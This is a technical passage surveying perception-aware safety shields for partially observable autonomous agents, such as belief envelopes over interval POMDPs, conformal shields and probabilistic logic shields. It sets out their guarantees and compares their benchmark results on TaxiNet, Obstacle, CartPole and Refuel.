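The guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their error levels. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 labels, and so 256 intervals, which means an overall confidence of 95% requires an error level of about 0.0002 for each. Such a small error level makes the intervals wider, so the shield blocks more actions. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same combination of Clopper–Pearson intervals and the union bound to verify a finished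 system offline. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does the same for a network's estimates of the state.

### The belief envelope

When the observation probabilities are intervals, a single history is consistent with many beliefs. The exact set of these beliefs can have a complicated shape, and its number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal replace this set with a belief envelope, which in their experiments consists of a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. The envelope contains every belief consistent with the history, and usually others.

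To update the envelope after an action a and an observation z, the program looks for the smallest and largest new probability of each state. The old belief b can be anywhere in the old envelope, and the probability w(s) of observing z in state s can be anywhere in its interval. The rest is Bayes' rule:

1. Predict: y(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)
2. Weight: u(s) = w(s) × y(s)
3. Normalise: b′(s) = u(s) / Σ u

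Computers can solve such a problem quickly if it is a linear program, meaning that the unknowns are only added together or multiplied by known numbers. Step 1 is already linear. Step 2 multiplies two unknowns, so the program replaces the product with inequalities. If y lies between L and U, and w between w⁻ and w⁺, then u = wy satisfies

- u ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻
- u ≥ w⁺y + Uw − Uw⁺
- u ≤ w⁻y + Uw − Uw⁻
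- u ≤ w⁺y + Lw − Lw⁺

The first inequality, for example, comes from expanding (y − L)(w − w⁻) ≥ 0. The inequalities also allow some values of u that differ from the product, so the envelope can be too large but never too small.

Step 3 divides by an unknown total. To remove this division, the program multiplies all unknowns by the same factor, chosen so that the rescaled values of u add up to one. This does not change the solution.

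### Testing an action

The shield also needs a perfect-perception shield, which Scarbro and Mangal build from a set C of safe states. It allows an action in a state if the next state will be in C with probability at least γ. An action's score under a belief b is the total probability that b assigns to states where the perfect-perception shield allows the action. The new shield allows the action if its lowest score over the envelope is at least a threshold β. The lowest score is found by solving another linear program.

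Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states and no transitions between them. The probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6 before the agent observes z. The sensor has only one other reading, so the probabilities of the two readings in each state must add up to one, which narrows the intervals for the probability of z.

| State | Interval for z | Interval for the other reading | Narrowed interval for z |
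|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The new probability of state 1 is lowest if its old probability was 0.4 and z is as unlikely as possible in state 1 and as likely as possible in state 2:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28 / 0.52 ≈ 0.538

It is highest in the opposite case:

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.871

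If an action is safe only in state 1, its lowest score is 0.538, so a shield with β = 0.6 blocks it. A shield that tracked a single belief, using the middle of each interval, would calculate a score of 0.73 and allow it.

The envelope lets the observation probabilities take different values within their intervals at every step. If the probabilities are unknown but constant, this is more cautious than necessary. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that different assumptions about such uncertainty can change both the best policy and its value. On TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with beliefs sampled from within the intervals. The envelope's score for an action averaged about 0.05 below the lowest sampled score when the probabilities could vary, and about 0.06 below when they stayed constant.

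### What the theorem promises

Suppose the agent starts in C and takes only actions that the shield allows. Scarbro and Mangal prove that, with probability at least λ over the random choice of the training data,

Pr(the agent stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H

Here λ is the confidence that all the intervals are correct. If they are, the true belief is in the envelope, so the perfect-perception shield allows the chosen action in the true state with probability at least β. The agent then stays in C with probability at least γ. Multiplying over H steps gives the bound. (The argument needs the perfect-perception shield to allow nothing outside C. Otherwise an action's score could come from states the agent can be in only if it has already left C.)

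All the models in the experiments have γ = 1. With H = 20, the bound is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, for β = 0.95, and it falls to 0.12 for β = 0.9. To guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps, a designer would need β ≈ 0.997, and an agent with a noisy network may rarely be that certain. The bound is a worst case, however. In the TaxiNet experiments with β = 0.95, about 66% of runs avoided failure when the observation probabilities were drawn at random.

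The experiments use an error level of 0.05 for the intervals. This gives λ = 0.95 only if 0.05 is the total error level across all the intervals. If each of TaxiNet's 256 intervals had an error level of 0.05, the union bound would give no guarantee.

The theorem also assumes that the shield always leaves the agent an action. The test doesn't ensure this, because it considers only the present action. At the fork, "forward" has a score of 1 even before the first look, but each turn then has a score of only 0.5, so with β = 0.95 the agent gets stuck, as it did with state-by-state intersection. A shield computed directly over beliefs could avoid this, but Scarbro and Mangal chose not to build one because computing it with interval probabilities scales poorly.

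### Four benchmarks and five shields

Scarbro and Mangal tested the envelope on four models. They modified Obstacle and Refuel from the earlier experiments on support-based shields. In their version of Refuel, the agent can no longer directly observe whether it has crashed or run out of fuel.

| Model | What the agent must do | States | Observations | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | stay on the taxiway | 16 | 16 | 20 |
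| Obstacle | move through a grid without hitting obstacles | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | avoid obstacles and keep enough fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

A controller trained by reinforcement learning without a shield proposed the actions. If the shield blocked a proposal, the agent took a random allowed action instead. Each condition had 200 runs, and each run failed, got stuck or finished safely. The table gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs when each run used observation probabilities drawn at random from the intervals. For each shield with a threshold, the table shows the results for the β with the fewest failures.

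| Shield | What it tracks | TaxiNet, failed / stuck | Obstacle, failed / stuck | CartPole, failed / stuck | Refuel, failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | only the latest observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single belief | one belief, from point estimates | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampling | 500 beliefs sampled from within the intervals | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
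| Envelope | bounds on all possible beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Support-based | the states it can't rule out | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many supports |

On TaxiNet, the support-based shield had an empty winning region, so it blocked almost every run from the start. This can happen when the states the agent might be in require conflicting actions. In the taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, a plane at the far left of the taxiway must turn right at once if it is heading left, but must not if it is already heading right. If the agent can't rule out either state, no action is safe. It is odd that 9% of runs failed when the shield had no action to allow, which suggests that some failed at a step the shield didn't control.

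In CartPole, by contrast, one observation almost identifies the state, so all the shields that could run did equally well, and the envelope would have added little.

The envelope is most useful between these extremes, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. On TaxiNet, it failed in 25.5% of runs with a threshold of 0.90, while the single belief failed in 35.5% with a threshold of 0.95. At 0.95 the envelope failed in 34% of runs, hardly fewer than the single belief. Each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the best result from nine thresholds is partly due to luck. Scarbro and Mangal also ran the models with fixed observation probabilities that an optimiser had chosen to maximise failures. There the envelope failed in 27% of runs and the single belief in 37.5%. But in further TaxiNet tests under such conditions, with β = 0.9 and eight interval widths, the lowest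 failure rates were 27% for the envelope and 29.5% for the single belief. The envelope got stuck in 19.5% of those runs and the single belief in 0.5%.

On Obstacle, about 6% of runs failed with the envelope and 80% got stuck. By comparison, 16% of runs failed with the single belief, a difference too large to be due to chance. Much of the difference comes from stopping runs early, since a stuck run can't fail later. Of the runs that did not get stuck, 28% failed with the envelope and 34% with the single belief. Whether fewer failures justify the stuck runs depends on whether the agent can stop safely.

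On Refuel, the observation shield, which is the simplest, gave the best results if the designer accepts a few failures. With β = 0.5, it finished 97% of runs safely, failed in 3% and never got stuck. The single belief finished 62% safely at the same threshold, and sampling finished at most 18.5% safely. The observation shield uses only the latest reading, so its uncertainty about the fuel never builds up. The comparison didn't include an unshielded agent, so the 97% may be mostly due to the controller.

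Computation limits the size of model the envelope can handle. Each step requires at least two linear programs per state, one for each bound, and each program has more than four unknowns per state. On TaxiNet, the envelope took 83 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 21 milliseconds for sampling and about 0.01 for the single belief. On Refuel, it would need at least 688 linear programs per step, each with over 1,300 unknowns. Sampling still ran on Refuel, at 0.38 seconds per decision, but it has no guarantee because it can miss the worst belief.

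### Conformal shields

Another approach keeps the network's uncertainty about each image and ignores the history. Conformal prediction turns a classifier that returns one label into one that returns a set of labels. In a simple version, the designer runs the network on calibration images it was not trained on and records the probability it gives to each image's correct label. The designer then picks a cut-off that about 95% of these probabilities exceed. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose probability is above the cut-off. This set includes the true state with probability at least 95%, apart from a small correction for the number of calibration images. It usually contains one label for a clear image and several for an ambiguous one.

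Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combine these sets with a perfect-perception shield and allow an action only if that shield allows it in every state in the set. They tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with a camera, which stood in for the taxiing plane. They used 5,500 images, 15% of them for calibration, and a model checker to compute the probabilities of failing and getting stuck. A higher coverage level made failures less likely but enlarged the sets, so more of them had no action that was allowed in every state. At 95% coverage, the robot was more likely to finish safely with this shield than with one that trusted the network's single best label. At 99% and 99.5%, it often got stuck and was less likely to finish safely.

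The 95% coverage relies on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples together with the new one would not change their joint distribution. Changing the policy can break this assumption even if the camera, lighting and network stay the same, because coverage is an average over all states and the policy determines how often the agent visits each one. Suppose the sets contain the true state 97% of the time for a plane heading straight but only 77% of the time for one heading right. If 90% of the calibration images show a plane heading straight and the rest show one heading right, coverage is 95%. If the shielded agent then spends half its time heading right, coverage falls to 87%.

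A shield changes the agent's behaviour, which can invalidate the calibration. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new data with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating, but leave it to future work to show whether this leads to a guarantee. They prove a safety bound only for agents that see the state. An interval POMDP avoids this problem because each interval applies to a single state, however often the agent visits it. But a model's state usually covers a range of real situations. TaxiNet's five distance ranges span 16 metres, and a new policy may bring the plane to parts of a range where the network makes more errors.

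Scarbro and Mangal compared the conformal shield with their own on data from the robot. These are the results with randomly drawn observation probabilities:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Envelope, β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief, β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

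The conformal shield had the fewest failures only when it stopped nearly every run. It has no memory, so it can't use earlier readings to narrow down a large set or correct a wrong one. The single belief finished the most runs safely, but nearly half of its runs failed. The comparison lists 200 runs for every row, though the published confidence intervals for the envelope and the single belief are consistent with 100 runs. The comparison also assumes that conditions do not change, so it doesn't test the weakness of the exchangeability assumption.

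### Making risky actions less likely

The shields above either allow an action or block it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead reduce the probability of an action according to its risk. If the learner's policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the shielded policy chooses it with probability

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

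where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy. A neural network estimates facts such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and a short logic program calculates the safety of each action from these estimates. In one example, the network reports an obstacle with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the learner was equally likely to accelerate or brake, and braking is always safe, the shield reduces the probability of accelerating from 50% to 22%.

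Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state, according to the safety model. This guarantee is much weaker than the others because it sets no limit on the remaining risk. An agent that keeps facing the same choice will eventually accelerate. The method also treats the network's probabilities as correct and keeps no belief that combines readings over time. However, it needs no full model of the environment, and the learner can adjust its policy through the shield's formula, so it also learns from the estimated risk of actions it never takes.

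The tests used two grid games and a car-racing game, with two versions of each and five training runs per version. The sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. Over all of training, agents using the method had 51% fewer violations than unshielded agents and 24.5% fewer than agents whose shield rounded each sensor reading to yes or no. Their returns were also slightly higher. In the racing game, the yes-or-no shield led to 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors didn't capture the car's inertia. In a game with moving ghosts, increasing the lookahead from one step to three reduced the normalised number of violations from 0.82 to 0.57. With four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds.

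The interval and conformal methods discard part of the network's output. In a confusion matrix, for example, a prediction of "left" counts the same at 51% confidence as at 99%. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, use the network's probabilities for each image directly in the belief update, and add a measure of its uncertainty for cases where those probabilities are unreliable. They use the resulting beliefs for planning and do not build a shield. Using these beliefs in a shield with a guarantee would require bounds on the error of the probabilities for individual images, which are harder to obtain than bounds on the error rate in each state.

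### When conditions change

Scarbro and Mangal describe their intervals as protection against changes between the data and deployment. The guarantee holds only if the new observation probabilities still lie within the intervals, but the width of the intervals depends on the sample size, not on how much conditions might change. Collecting more images under the same conditions narrows the intervals, so the guarantee covers less change.

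Real changes can be far larger. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) gives separate confusion matrices for TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. The published excerpt covers four of the network's possible estimates. Among its images of a plane on the centreline and heading straight, the network was right for 91% in bright conditions and 44% in the dark, where it read 54% as heading left. A 95% interval for accuracy on the bright images would run from about 89% to 93%. An agent with a shield built from the bright images would treat its readings after sunset as far more reliable than they are, and the belief update might not reveal the error.

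None of these shields' guarantees cover such a change if the data did not include it. The same is true of a dirty lens, a new airport, or an object on the taxiway that the model has no state for. The guarantees that combine readings over time also don't cover errors that persist from one image to the next, even if the average error rates stay the same. The adaptive method for pedestrians in the previous section could respond to new errors because the robot observed where people went. A taxiing plane never receives its true position, so it can't detect that its error rate has risen.

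A designer who can foresee a change can include it in the model. For lighting, the designer can collect data in both light and dark and use intervals wide enough for both, but this makes the shield more cautious at all times. The designer can instead add the lighting to the hidden state. The agent can then infer from its readings that it is probably dark, and the model can represent errors that persist because the light doesn't change. However, each yes-or-no condition added this way doubles the number of states, and the envelope was already too slow with 82 states.
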